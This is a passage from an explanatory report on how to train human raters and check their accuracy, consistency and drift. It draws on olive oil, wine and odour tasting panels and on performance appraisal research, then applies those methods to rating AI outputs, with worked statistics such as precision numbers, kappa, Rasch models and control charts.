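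Gill, Mclean and colleagues (2015), in *Immediate feedback training for difference from control panels*, later compared immediate feedback with results emailed after each training day. Both groups started and finished with similar accuracy, but the group with immediate feedback was steadier during training and more confident. That may help to keep people on a panel, though their confidence isn't evidence that their judgments are accurate.

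### When the feedback stops

In real work, nobody shows assessors the correct range. In *Suspending continual feedback and its effect on panel performance*, Findlay, Castura and Lesschaeve (2003) tested both red wine panels without feedback, having them score five unfamiliar wines on the days after the fourth, sixth, eighth and tenth training sessions. The researchers compared how well the panels distinguished the wines, how far their scores were from the targets and how closely members agreed. The conference abstract gives no results, so it doesn't establish whether the panels kept their accuracy.

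The design is worth copying because unfamiliar wines prevent trainees from succeeding by remembering the answers, and repeating the test during the course shows whether more sessions still help. Trainees who score well only while the computer is correcting them need more practice.

### A panel that sets its own targets

Elgaard and colleagues tested training a panel with its own average as the assigned value. They randomly divided 17 people, all with some experience of descriptive panels, into two groups for nine one-hour sessions on beer. Eight people trained against fixed targets from an expert beer panel. The other nine trained against their own average from the previous scoring session, so their targets changed whenever that average did. Both groups received on-screen feedback.

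The second group did better by the usual measures. It finished about 10 points from its targets on a 100-point scale, compared with 16 for the group with fixed targets. In the final evaluation, which had no feedback, it also repeated its own scores more closely on nine of the 11 attributes. However, the second group's targets were its own recent averages, which are easier to be close to than fixed targets.

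Comparing the groups with the expert panel gave a different result on some attributes. The experts had scored the malty flavour of Carlsberg at 60. The group with fixed targets moved towards that score, but the members of the other group learned to agree with one another on a score of around 30 to 35.

The evidence for training with fixed expert targets is mixed. The group trained without them rated Carlsberg's hoppy flavour closer to the experts' ratings. The group that had targets also moved away from them on several attributes, though the researchers think more training would correct this. Both groups arranged the five beers in nearly the same way, with a similarity coefficient of 0.92, where 1 means identical. The choice of training might not matter to a company that only wants to know which beers resemble each other, but it would matter if the company wanted a malty flavour score to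 mean the same thing in two laboratories.

The experiment shows how a panel can become more precise without getting closer to an outside standard. The expert targets were also scores from a panel, so the experiment compares an internal consensus with an outside one and can't show that 60 was the true intensity of the malty flavour.

### Turek's extra 60 hours

Turek tested whether longer training improves an odour panel. Twelve people qualified during the first course, which lasted 20 hours and followed the European odour standard. One dropped out, and the other 11 received 60 more hours of training based on methods from food laboratories. They learned to recognise 13 substances, including acetic acid and geosmin, which smells of wet earth. They also practised describing smells and detecting small differences in strength.

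The panel ranked ten samples of n-butanol by strength at the end of each stage. Turek reports that the rankings agreed more closely after the second course, though the weakest samples remained difficult. The article presents this as a comparison of two panels, but they were largely the same people before and after training. Without a control group, it is unclear how much of the change came from the new curriculum rather than from practice or familiarity with the test.

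The evidence is also mainly graphical. In one set of plots, the assessors' points are less scattered after the extra training, and in another their curves are smoother and closer together. Turek gives no statistical test of the difference. The plots compare the assessors' rankings with the group's ranking rather than with the correct order of the ten samples, which was known from their concentrations. Counting the misplaced samples before and after the extra training would have measured trueness.

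At the end, the assessors also took an identification test of 30 smells, and each scored more than 72 out of 90 (80%), well above the 65% pass mark. They could therefore name smells reasonably well after 80 hours in total, but we can't tell how much they had learned, because Turek reports no earlier identification test.

### Training people to judge behaviour

Many qualities of AI outputs are more abstract than smells, which have chemical causes. The closest well-studied case is job performance appraisal, where managers might score an employee's leadership or sensitivity. In frame-of-reference training, trainees study a definition of each quality and examples of strong and weak behaviour. They then score a practice case, compare their scores with a target score and hear why the target is correct. These steps closely match the training of a sensory panel, except that trainees score a video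 of a manager instead of a sample of oil.

*Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis that covered more than four times as many studies as its 1994 predecessor, found that this training improves accuracy. The gain depends on how researchers define accuracy, and was largest for two measures, one of which was Borman's differential accuracy. That measure is based on the correlation between a rater's scores and the correct scores for different people on the same quality, so a rater who is always one point too strict can still do well on it. The training may therefore improve judgments of who performed better more than it corrects general strictness.

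Another method teaches raters to observe and remember specific behaviour, for example by taking notes. According to *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*, the 1994 meta-analysis found that this raised the accuracy of ratings by 0.77 standard deviations and the accuracy of observations by 0.49. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average trained rater would rate more accurately than about 78% of untrained raters. However, few studies have tested the method, and one of them was inconclusive.

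The most useful study for training raters of AI outputs is *Rater training*, an experiment that tested the parts of frame-of-reference training separately. Repeated practice improved accuracy, and feedback on the practice scores improved it further. Instruction on what counts as good or bad performance made raters agree more, but did not make them more accurate than a carefully designed control group. An evaluator who measured only agreement would have wrongly concluded that the instruction improved accuracy.

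Studies of examiners in health care give mixed results:

- Watari, Ohtsuka and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of online frame-of-reference training on assessment accuracy*, randomly assigned 36 physical therapists, who would be scoring students' practical skills, either to two 90-minute online sessions or to studying the scoring guide alone. The trained group agreed more closely with the correct scores, both immediately and at a later follow-up.
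- *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, a review, describes an experiment by Weitz and colleagues with 21 doctors. Some attended a 90-minute workshop where they scored four videos and discussed them. The workshop had no measurable effect on accuracy, but it made the doctors stricter.
- In *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument*, training raised the intraclass correlation between raters of doctors' teaching from 0.04 to 0.64. Exact agreement with an expert's ratings also improved, by 36%.

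These studies differ in length, subject and method, so they don't show why one course worked and another did not. They do show that it is unsafe to assume a short workshop has calibrated anyone. The effect of training can last for a while after the course ends. *Retention of Assessment Center Rater Training* (2016) tested people immediately after frame-of-reference training and again after two weeks without using it, and found that their ratings were closer to experts' ratings than a control group's.

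In most of this research, "accurate" means close to the experts' scores. If the experts share a mistaken idea of leadership, training will pass it on.

### What AI datasets borrow from this routine

The rating projects described earlier use different parts of this course. *SafeTutors* comes closest to the full course, because it tested raters against reference labels before they started rating. The borderline examples in its training are particularly useful, because raters can learn the obvious cases from a definition but need examples to see where one category ends and another begins.

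*ADAPTS* required its clinical raters to agree closely with each other, while *SafeTutors* required each rater to match an answer key. Raters who shared a misunderstanding could pass the first test but fail the second, if the key was right.

The raters for *When Empathy Misses the Goal* and for the study of audio judges discussed their practice scores instead. Discussion can expose an ambiguous definition, so it is worth holding early, but raters can't check their scores against a correct answer unless someone has set one beforehand.

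*TASTE* kept only the labels its researchers were strongly confident in after discussion. This is reasonable for building a clean answer key, but it also raises agreement by removing the items people were most likely to disagree on. The result is therefore weak evidence of how people would do on ordinary cases.

### Agreement after discussion

Suppose two raters judge whether each of 100 texts overstates its evidence. Each rater is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right on about 64 texts and both wrong on about 4, so they will agree on about 68 and disagree on the other 32, where one of them is wrong.

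Now they discuss those 32 texts until they agree. Their agreement rises to 100%, but their accuracy depends on who gives way:

| Who wins the 32 arguments | Agreement after discussion | Correct labels after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| The rater who is wrong, every time | 100% | 64% |
| Each rater equally often, regardless of who is right | 100% | 80% |
| The rater who is right, every time | 100% | 96% |

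Discussion that ends in perfect agreement can therefore make the labels much more accurate, make them less accurate or leave their accuracy unchanged. The 100% agreement is also not a reliable guide to how often the raters will agree when they next work alone. If they settled each case without learning a general rule, they will agree on about 68 of the next 100 texts, as before.

Researchers who report agreement between raters should calculate it from the scores raters gave before discussing the texts with each other. To test whether the discussion taught the raters anything, researchers should have them score new texts alone, because raters may remember the group's decisions about the old texts without understanding them.

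Discussion can also make scores less independent. When three people score separately, some of their errors cancel in the average. If two of them adopt the third person's score after a discussion, the average contains that person's full error, and the identical scores make it look more precise than it is.

### Reference texts for overstated certainty

Overstated certainty is a fairly simple attribute to try this kind of training on. It could be defined as expressing more confidence in a claim than the accompanying source justifies. Raters would score it from 0 to 10, ignoring whether the claim is important and whether it later turns out to be true. An overly cautious text would score 0, because excessive caution is a different attribute.

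Suppose the source describes one trial in which 40 people took either a supplement or a dummy pill. Those who took the supplement slept 20 minutes longer on average, but the difference could be due to chance. The panel leader could write four reference texts:

| Reference text | Assigned value |
|---|---|
| In one small trial, people who took the supplement slept longer, but this could be due to chance. | 0 |
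| The supplement probably helps people sleep longer. | 3 |
| The supplement helps people sleep longer. | 6 |
| Scientists have proved that the supplement helps people sleep longer. | 9 |

The order of these texts doesn't depend on a vote, because the panel leader has stated the same claim with more certainty in each one without changing the source. The scores assigned to them are a convention, as they are for rancid oil, since nothing in the language makes the third text exactly twice as overstated as the second.

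Trainees could easily learn to react to words like "proved" without reading the source. To prevent this, the leader would pair some of the same sentences with stronger evidence. If the source instead described 12 large, well-run trials that all found longer sleep, "The supplement helps people sleep longer" would score 0. A rater who still gave it a 6 would be scoring how confident the wording is rather than how much it overstates the evidence.

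Training would follow the same order as for wine. Trainees would first decide whether texts overstated their sources at all, then rank four versions of a new text, and then give scores. They would score each text alone before seeing its assigned value and an explanation. Every session would need new topics, because people remember a sentence about sleep more easily than the taste of one red wine among 20.

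The texts should also cover the whole scale. If all the assigned values were between 4 and 6, a trainee who answered 5 every time would never be more than one point off. With values of 0, 3, 6 and 9, the same trainee would miss by three points on average.

Some sources would be harder to use because reasonable specialists could disagree about them, for example about whether three medium-sized trials justify "probably". The leader could leave such cases out of early training or ask several specialists to score them separately. A value assigned from those scores would be a consensus and should carry a wider range.

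The panel leader could require trainees to do well in two consecutive sessions, on new topics and without feedback, before they start work. A first trial should also include a control group that practises on the same texts without seeing the assigned values. If both groups improved equally, the company could skip the feedback.

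## Measuring the accuracy and consistency of raters

After training, assessors judge samples whose correct scores nobody knows. The panel leader therefore has to work out from their scores who is still reliable, mainly by repeating samples and occasionally adding a reference sample.

### Four checks for olive oil panels

The International Olive Council's *Internal quality control guidelines for sensory analysis laboratories* (June 2026 revision) suggest that checks make up at least 9% of samples. A panel tastes no more than 12 samples a day, so one hidden repeat among 11 others is enough on a full day. The panel should also taste at least one reference sample in each month it works.

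The precision number (PN) measures whether a taster gives the same oil the same score twice:

PN = sum of (first score − second score)² / number of repeated oils

The deviation number (DN) measures how far the taster is from the rest of the panel:

DN = sum of (taster's score − panel's median)² / number of oils

The leader calculates both from the same six to ten repeated oils, using only one of the taster's two scores for the deviation number. If either number is above 2.0, the taster needs training. The guidelines give this example, with the second score used for the deviation number:

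| Oil | Taster, first score | Taster, second score | Panel's median, second tasting | Squared difference between taster's scores | Squared difference from panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.49 | 0.01 |

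The squared differences add up to 1.31 and 1.00. Dividing by six gives a precision number of 0.22 and a deviation number of 0.17, so the taster passes easily.

The deviation number doesn't show whether a taster scores above or below the panel's median. At the second tasting, this taster scored all six oils below the median, by about 0.4 points on average. A taster who scored three oils above the median and three below it could have the same deviation number. The Council therefore tells leaders to use control charts to find the direction of the differences.

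The leader needs both numbers because neither is enough to identify every unreliable taster. A taster who scored every oil 4 would have a perfect precision number of 0, but the leader could see the problem in the deviation number if the oils differed enough. A high deviation number doesn't prove that the taster is wrong, because the panel may have missed something. In the 2012 edition of its standard on monitoring panels, ISO warns that a biased assessor may be one of superior ability. Similarly, a rater who looks up every reference in a chatbot's answer may be the only one to notice that a reference is invented. Reference samples help because the leader can compare the taster's scores with the assigned value instead of the panel's median.

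A limit of 2.0 is fairly lenient. If a taster's errors are random, the expected precision number is twice the variance of those errors, so 2.0 corresponds to a standard deviation of one point on the 10-point scale. If the errors also follow a bell curve and the leader uses six oils, a taster with a standard deviation of 0.7, the figure the Council gives for the method, would fail about 6% of the time. A taster with a standard deviation of 1.4 would still pass about 20% of the time.

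The leader can also calculate the taster's z-score for each reference sample, as in training. Here the warning limit of 2 and the action limit of 3 apply to each sample, not to a session's average.

The normalised error (En) checks the whole panel. It compares the panel's two medians, M₁ and M₂, for the same oil:

En = |M₁ − M₂| / √(U₁² + U₂²)

En is the difference between the two medians divided by the square root of the sum of their squared uncertainties (U), and the panel passes if En is 1.0 or less. Each U is 1.96 times the standard deviation of that median. The laboratory can use the method's standard deviation of 0.7 for both medians, which makes each U 1.37 and the square root 1.94. The medians can therefore differ by about 1.9 points on a 10-point scale and the panel will still pass.

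A difference of this size can change an oil's commercial category. A fruity oil is classed as virgin if its main defect scores 3.5 or less, and as ordinary if the defect scores more than 3.5 but no more than 6. A panel could score the defect 2.6 at the first tasting and 4.5 at the second, and the day's results would still be valid. The panel also has a precision number, with the same limit of 2.0, which averages the squared differences over six to ten oils. The squared difference for this oil is 3.6, but small differences for the other oils can keep the average within the limit.

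### One taster, two verdicts

At least once a year, the leader should also test each taster's competence on oils with well-established values. A taster scores 1 on an oil for naming the right category and giving an intensity close enough to the assigned value, and 0 otherwise. A taster whose median score is 1 counts as competent.

The Council offers two definitions of "close enough". Rule A accepts scores within two standard deviations of the assigned value, while rule B accepts scores within the assigned value's confidence limits. In the guidelines' example, the choice of rule decides the verdict:

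| | Oil 1 (fruitiness) | Oil 2 (defect) | Oil 3 (defect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taster's score | 3.9 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Assigned value | 4.3 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Accepted under rule A | 1.9 to 6.7 | 0 to 2.0 | 3.6 to 8.6 |
| Accepted under rule B | 3.4 to 5.2 | 0.6 to 1.3 | 4.9 to 7.2 |
| Result under rule A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Result under rule B | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The taster is competent under rule A but not under rule B, and the leader may choose either rule. Both have drawbacks. Rule A accepts a score for oil 2 that is double the assigned value. Rule B's limits describe how precisely the laboratories know the oil's value. These limits generally get narrower as more laboratories score the oil, so a taster could fail simply because the oil was better studied.

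The share of raters who "qualified" to judge AI outputs means little without the acceptance rule. A company that picks the rule after seeing the scores can decide who qualifies.

### Analysis of variance

Analysis of variance (ANOVA) splits the variation in a set of scores according to where it comes from. For one assessor, it compares the variation between products with the variation between repeated scores for the same product:

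F = mean square between products / mean square between repeats

A mean square is a sum of squared differences divided by the number of independent comparisons it is based on. A large F means that the assessor's scores differ between products by more than random error would explain. ISO counts an assessor as distinguishing the products on an attribute if chance alone would produce an F that large less than 5% of the time.

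Mei, one of the five imaginary assessors in the earlier example, scored oil A 0 and 4, and oil B 4 and 8. Her averages matched the assigned values of 2 and 6, but her scores were too inconsistent to show that she can tell the oils apart. Her mean square is 16 between the oils and 8 between repeats, so F is 2, and with so few scores it would have to exceed 18.5.

For a whole panel, ANOVA also separates differences between people. These are the results for all five assessors in March:

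| Source of variation | What it includes | Mean square |
|---|---|---|
| Oils | The difference between the average scores for oils A and B | 51.2 |
| Assessors | Differences in people's overall averages, such as Jonas's high scores | 3.2 |
| Interaction | Differences in how far apart people place the oils | 3.2 |
| Repeats | Random error | 1.6 |

Dividing the interaction by the random error gives F, which tests whether the panel agrees about the difference between the oils. Here F is 2, below the 3.5 needed for significance, so the test doesn't detect disagreement. Yet Omar gave both oils the same score and accounts for 80% of the interaction. The test misses this because Mei's inconsistent scores make the random error so large. One erratic rater can hide another rater's inability to tell the samples apart, so a panel leader has to check individuals as well as the panel.

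### Different use of the scale

A significant interaction between panellists and products can arise because panellists rank the products differently, or because they agree on the ranking but some spread their scores more widely than others. *Panel and Panelist Performance in the Sensory Evaluation of Black Ripe Olives* (López-López, Sánchez-Gómez and colleagues, 2019) reports both problems in a panel of 14 experienced people. One panellist gave an olive sample the highest score for red skin, while another ranked it second lowest. The first panellist also used a narrower part of the scale than a third panellist did.

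The 2021 edition of ISO's monitoring standard suggests that the panel leader plot an assessor's average for each product against the panel's and draw the best-fitting line. Good agreement means a correlation and slope close to 1 and an intercept close to 0. An assessor who always scores two points above the panel would have a perfect correlation and slope but an intercept of 2. With fewer than six products, the correlation can reach 0.7 by chance.

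*Sensory Panel Performance Evaluation* points out a flaw in comparing an assessor's scores with the panel average. The average includes the assessor's own scores, which makes agreement look better than it is. The panel leader should leave that assessor's scores out of the average.

The mixed assessor model builds the slope into the analysis of variance. In a slightly rearranged form, it is:

score = overall average + assessor's level + *b* × (product's distance from the overall average) + disagreement + random error

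The slope *b* is 1 for a rater who spreads scores as widely as the panel does, above 1 for one who spreads them more widely, and between 0 and 1 for one who spreads them less widely. A negative slope suggests that the rater has misunderstood the scale.

Suppose two assessors, Lena and Tariq, score four oils:

| | Oil 1 | Oil 2 | Oil 3 | Oil 4 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of the panel | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 1 |
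| Lena | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Tariq | 1.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 8.5 | 1 |

Lena's and Tariq's squared differences from the panel each add up to 5, so ordinary ANOVA treats the two raters as equally far from the panel. The mixed assessor model attributes all of Lena's differences to her use of the scale and all of Tariq's to disagreement with the panel. Lena needs to practise with strong and weak reference samples, while Tariq may be confusing two attributes.

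Even on sensory panels, raters often use the scale differently. *Taking individual scaling differences into account by analyzing profile data* (2015) applied a model that accounts for these differences to 8,619 attributes from 369 datasets and found them in 45.3% of the attributes. Product differences were significant for 66.1% of attributes under this model, compared with 60.3% under the traditional analysis, which counts differences in scale use as error.

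The correction is less suitable when the exact scores matter. If a company blocks every answer that scores 7 or more for harm, it would block nothing in this set based on the scores of a rater with Lena's habits, even though she ranks the answers correctly. The company needs to retrain her or convert her scores before it applies the threshold.

### Kappa, alpha and Rasch models

Researchers who work with AI ratings mostly report agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how often two raters choose the same label, after allowing for chance:

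κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The same percentage of agreement can give very different kappas, depending on how common the label is. This matters for deception and serious harm, which may be rare in the outputs that raters see. Suppose two raters each call 10 of 100 answers deceptive, but only five answers get that label from both. They also agree that 85 are honest, so they agree on 90% overall. Two people who each picked 10 answers at random would agree 82% of the time, which makes kappa 0.44. If each rater had called 50 answers deceptive and they still agreed on 90, kappa would be 0.80.

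Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, allows for missing scores and can treat a difference of three points as worse than a difference of one:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

In the olive oil example, Ines scored the two oils 2 and 6, while Jonas scored them 4 and 8. The correlation between their scores is 1, but alpha, which is calculated from squared differences, is 0.7 because Jonas scored each oil 2 points higher. Neither statistic shows which of them is right.

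Many-facet Rasch models estimate how strict each rater is. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used them on a set of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had labelled for hate speech by answering ten questions about each comment. The model is:

log(P<sub>k</sub> / P<sub>k−1</sub>) = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − severity of the rater − threshold for answer *k*

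Here P<sub>k</sub> is the probability that the rater gives answer *k*, and P<sub>k−1</sub> is the probability of the next milder answer. Suppose a comment's hatefulness is 1, and the question's difficulty and the threshold are both 0. A rater with a severity of 0 is about 2.7 times as likely to give the stronger answer as the milder one. For a rater with a severity of 1, the two answers are equally likely.

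Here, a more severe rater requires more evidence before calling a comment hateful. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies the same kind of model to the quality of summaries, where a more severe rater gives lower marks. In both cases, the model can estimate the score an item would have received from a rater of average severity. A chapter from the Council of Europe uses this method to correct marks on a writing test.

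The correction only works if raters have scored some of the same items or are linked through other raters. Otherwise the model can't separate a strict rater from one who happened to get worse items. The model also assumes that each rater's severity is constant, although *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes that severity can drift. The basic model doesn't give each rater a separate slope, so raters like Lena fit it poorly. Sachdeva and Boudol treat a poor fit as information about the raters, the questions or the attribute rather than a reason to change the model.

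Rasch models can also reveal problems with the answer scale that agreement statistics miss. Nine language models agreed fairly well on the question about violence, with an alpha of 0.758, but their thresholds were out of order, meaning the bar for a stronger answer was sometimes lower than the bar for a milder one. Human raters had similar trouble with the question about genocide, and the researchers who created the dataset reduced its five answers to two.

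### Sensitivity and criterion

Many judgments of AI outputs are yes-or-no decisions, such as whether an answer contains a false statement. If the correct judgments are known, signal detection theory can provide separate measures of how well raters distinguish the two kinds of text and how readily they say "yes".

The calculation uses the hit rate (H), which is how often the rater flags a text that contains a false statement, and the false-alarm rate (F), which is how often the rater flags an accurate text. The function *z* converts each rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1.

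Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of 0 means that the rater can't tell the texts apart. A negative criterion means that the rater says "yes" readily, while a positive one means that the rater is cautious. Suppose four people judge 100 texts with a false statement and 100 without:

| Rater | False texts flagged | Accurate texts flagged | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
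| Priya | 84 | 16 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Marek | 93 | 31 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Yusuf | 69 | 7 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Greta | 69 | 31 | 1.0 | 0 |

Yusuf and Greta catch the same number of false texts, but Greta also flags 31 accurate ones and is much worse at telling false texts from accurate ones. She needs practice at finding errors. Marek and Yusuf are as good as Priya at telling the two apart but need clearer instructions about how sure they should be before they flag a text.

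Marek and Yusuf would still score poorly on a test of agreement. Marek flags 24 more of the false texts than Yusuf and 24 more of the accurate ones, so they must disagree on at least 48 of the 200 texts, and their kappa can't exceed 0.55. An evaluator who saw only this figure might dismiss one of them as unskilled, even though they differ only in caution.

The best criterion depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how common false statements are. If only 10 of 1,000 texts were false, Marek would flag about 307 accurate texts and Yusuf about 69. Marek's criterion might suit a first screening, but Yusuf's would be better for a company that punished a model for every flag.

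### Inconsistent people and reliable averages

Experienced raters can still be inconsistent. Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, tested between 65 and 70 expert judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four received a flight of 30 wines, including three samples from the same bottle. Only about 10% of the judges kept their scores for the identical samples within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold.

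The samples came from one bottle, so differences between bottles can't explain the results. Tiredness or the taste of the previous wine might explain them, but these also affect the scores of wines competing for medals. The judges were rating quality, which is partly a matter of taste, and Hodgson found them more consistent about wines they disliked. The study therefore doesn't show that experts are equally inconsistent about a defined attribute, such as bitterness. Even so, its results are a reason to test the precision of doctors or security specialists who judge AI outputs, rather than rely on their qualifications.

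Averaging ratings from many people can compensate for inconsistent individual raters. In *TasteBench*, untrained consumers rated how closely plant-based foods resembled the animal products they imitate. The median taster ordered pairs of products the same way as the rest of the panel only 65% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The tasters' alpha was also low, at 0.077, but their average ranking had a split-half reliability of 0.825.

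The Spearman–Brown formula shows how this can happen. If one person's scores have reliability *r*, the average of *k* people has reliability:

r<sub>k</sub> = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Reliability here is roughly the expected correlation between the average scores of two similar groups of raters. It rises with the number of raters in each group, *k*, because averaging more scores cancels out more of the individual errors.

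Every product in *TasteBench* had at least 100 ratings, so half a panel would have about 50. If alpha is a fair estimate of one person's reliability, the formula predicts:

50 × 0.077 / (1 + 49 × 0.077) = 0.81

This is close to the reported 0.825. The match may be partly a coincidence, because the benchmark uses 0.825 as a ceiling for the share of pairs that a model can order correctly, while the formula predicts a correlation. The calculation still shows that the average of 50 people's ratings can be fairly stable even when those people barely agree.

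With the three to five ratings per item that are common in AI safety datasets, the individual's reliability matters much more:

| Reliability of one person | Average of 3 people | Average of 5 people | Average of 50 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.077 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.81 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Five raters with a reliability of 0.4 each are together almost as reliable as 50 with a reliability of 0.077 each. An evaluator can therefore choose between training a few people and hiring many. Training is attractive when each judgment takes a long time or requires expertise, because hiring many raters, such as 50 doctors, would then be expensive.

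The formula assumes that people's errors are independent, so it doesn't allow for errors that all the raters share, such as trusting fluent writing.

### Blind replicates of text

Raters recognise text more easily than oil, so a rater who scores the same text twice may repeat the earlier score from memory and look more precise. Suppose a rater's precision number would be 3 without memory, well above the Council's limit. If the rater remembers 40% of the scores and repeats them exactly, the expected number falls to 1.8, which is within the limit.

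**Long gaps.** The simplest solution is to wait before repeating an item. The Council lets laboratories repeat the same oil on different days over a period of up to six months if they store it properly. Text is easier to store because it doesn't degrade. But a long gap delays the discovery of an unreliable rater, and some raters will have left by then. It also mixes random error with drift, because a rater who has become stricter will give different scores even if they are consistent on any one day. Raters may also have learned something relevant between the two ratings, such as that a claim in the text is false. The method also requires lasting identifiers so that the company can match each rater's earlier and later scores.

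Rewording a text before a rater scores it again allows a shorter gap between the two ratings, but it may change the attribute being rated. "The supplement helps people sleep longer" expresses more certainty than "The supplement can help people sleep longer", so a careful rater should score them differently. The evaluator can measure this effect by having many raters score both versions, half in each order. If the group scores the paraphrase one point higher on average, the wording is the likely cause, and the evaluator can subtract that point from each paraphrase score before judging any individual's consistency. This takes many additional ratings, and raters may still recognise the subject.

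**Matched items.** The evaluator can instead write a new text with the same assigned value, for example one on another topic with the same number and type of planted errors. The rater then can't rely on memory, but the evaluator has to have the pairs written and tested, and small mismatches between the texts make the rater look less consistent. A rater whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.7 should have a precision number of about 1. If the two texts in each pair really differ by one point, the expected number rises to about 2, and an adequate rater will fail almost half the time. The method also works only for attributes that a writer can control.

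**Linked questions.** Surveys often check consistency by asking for the same information in two ways. In *How to measure consumer's inconsistency in sensory testing?*, Sipos, Ágoston and colleagues asked 100 consumers how much they liked attributes such as sweetness in ten kinds of biscuit, and whether there was too much or too little of each attribute. People should generally like an attribute more when its strength is closer to "just about right". Of 9,000 pairs of answers, 28 combined the highest liking score with "far too much" or "not enough at all".

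A rater could score a text for overstated certainty and underline the sentences responsible. A score of 6 with nothing underlined would be a contradiction. This check needs no second reading, so the cost is low and raters have no earlier score to remember. But it tests only whether the answers from one reading are consistent with each other. A rater could give the text 6 today and 2 next week and pass both times by underlining different sentences.

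For short comments, exact repeats after a few weeks are probably the best choice, since a rater who labels hundreds a day is unlikely to remember many of them. Exact repeats are less practical for long records of what an AI agent did during a task. If each record takes an hour to read, one repeat for every ten new records takes up one of every 11 hours of work, and raters will easily remember an unusual incident. Matched items are better for these records if the evaluator can plant the same kind of misconduct in different tasks.

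Asking raters after each scoring session which repeated texts they recognised lets the evaluator calculate the precision number separately for recognised and unrecognised texts. If the number is much lower for the recognised texts, the rater is probably remembering earlier scores, and the unrecognised texts give a better estimate of the rater's precision.

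## Detecting drift and recalibrating

A taster who passes every test in January may score the same oils differently by June. Panel leaders look for this drift by testing tasters on a fixed schedule and charting the results, which can reveal a slow change before any single result looks alarming.

### The checking schedule

The International Olive Council recommends a hidden repeat on every tasting day, even if fewer would meet the 9% minimum. On a day with three oils and one repeat, the share is a third. The repeats should come at random positions and cover as wide a range of intensities as possible. After a holiday or other long break, the panel leader must run the checks before the panel analyses any samples.

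The monthly reference sample takes more preparation. As in training, the laboratory can use oil from a proficiency test or, if none is available, a characterised oil, which for this purpose must be compared with at least three accredited panels. The laboratory also has to determine how long the oil will keep; control samples can last for a year in the refrigerator.

A company that rates AI outputs could use reference texts weekly or even daily. Checking raters after a break would also be useful, because freelancers may return from another project that defined "harmful" differently.

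### Reading a control chart

On the Council's chart for reference samples, each point is a z-score. The centre line is at 0, with lines on either side for the warning limit of 2 and the action limit of 3. Any of these patterns means that a taster is out of control:

- one result beyond an action line
- two results in a row between the warning and action lines
- ten results in a row on the same side of the centre, within the warning lines.

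On a control chart, seven results in a row on one side of the centre line count as a trend towards being out of control. One result in 20 between the warning and action lines is acceptable.

Suppose a taster has not drifted, so each result is equally likely to fall above or below the centre, whatever the previous result was. The chance that seven results all fall on the same side is:

2 × (1/2)⁷ = 1/64, or about 1.6%

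The chance of a run of ten results is 1/512, or about 0.2%. The true figures are slightly lower because the results must also stay within the warning lines. If the results follow a bell curve, the other two patterns are about as rare as a run of ten. Seven in a row is much more common, so there is good reason to treat it only as a trend.

These figures are for one set of seven or ten results, but a run can start at many points on a long chart. An unchanged taster has about a 5% chance of a run of seven in 12 monthly results, and about a 25% chance in 40 results, the length of the Council's example charts. A leader who charts ten tasters separately has about a 43% chance of seeing at least one false trend in a year, if the tasters' errors are unrelated. A run of seven is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that a taster has drifted.

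Leaders need the rules about runs of results on one side of the centre line because a small drift rarely produces an extreme result. If a taster's scores rise by 0.7 points, which is the method's standard deviation, only about 2% of results will be above the upper action line. But 84% will be above the centre line, so seven results in a row have about a 30% chance of all being above it. However, seven monthly results take half a year to collect. A company that inserted a reference text every working day could collect seven in a week and a half.

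A run also doesn't show when the problem began. A taster who has always scored half a point too high can produce the same run as one who started doing so recently, so the leader has to look at the earlier part of the chart.

### When the whole panel drifts

Suppose an olive oil panel gradually starts to overrate rancidity. Each month, it tastes a different routine oil twice, without knowing about the repeat, and a reference oil with an assigned value of 5.0:

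| Month | Routine oil, panel's two medians | Largest gap between a taster and the median | Reference oil, panel's median | z-score for reference oil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 3.0, 3.1 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 0 |
| February | 4.6, 4.5 | 0.4 | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| March | 2.9, 3.0 | 0.5 | 5.8 | 1.1 |
| April | 5.1, 5.1 | 0.3 | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| May | 3.8, 3.7 | 0.4 | 6.6 | 2.3 |
| June | 4.4, 4.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 2.9 |

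The panel looks excellent on every measure except the last. Its precision number for the six routine oils is about 0.01, and no taster's deviation number can be above 0.2, both well below the limit of 2.0. The tasters use the same shifted standard each time they taste a routine oil, so their scores match. The median shifts with their scores, so nobody appears to deviate from it.

Only the reference oil shows that the panel is now scoring two points too high. The May and June results both fall between the warning and action lines, so the panel is out of control in June. If the drift affects all oils equally, June's routine oil should have scored 2.4 instead of 4.4. A fruity oil with a defect score of 2.4 belongs in the virgin category, but the panel classed it as ordinary.

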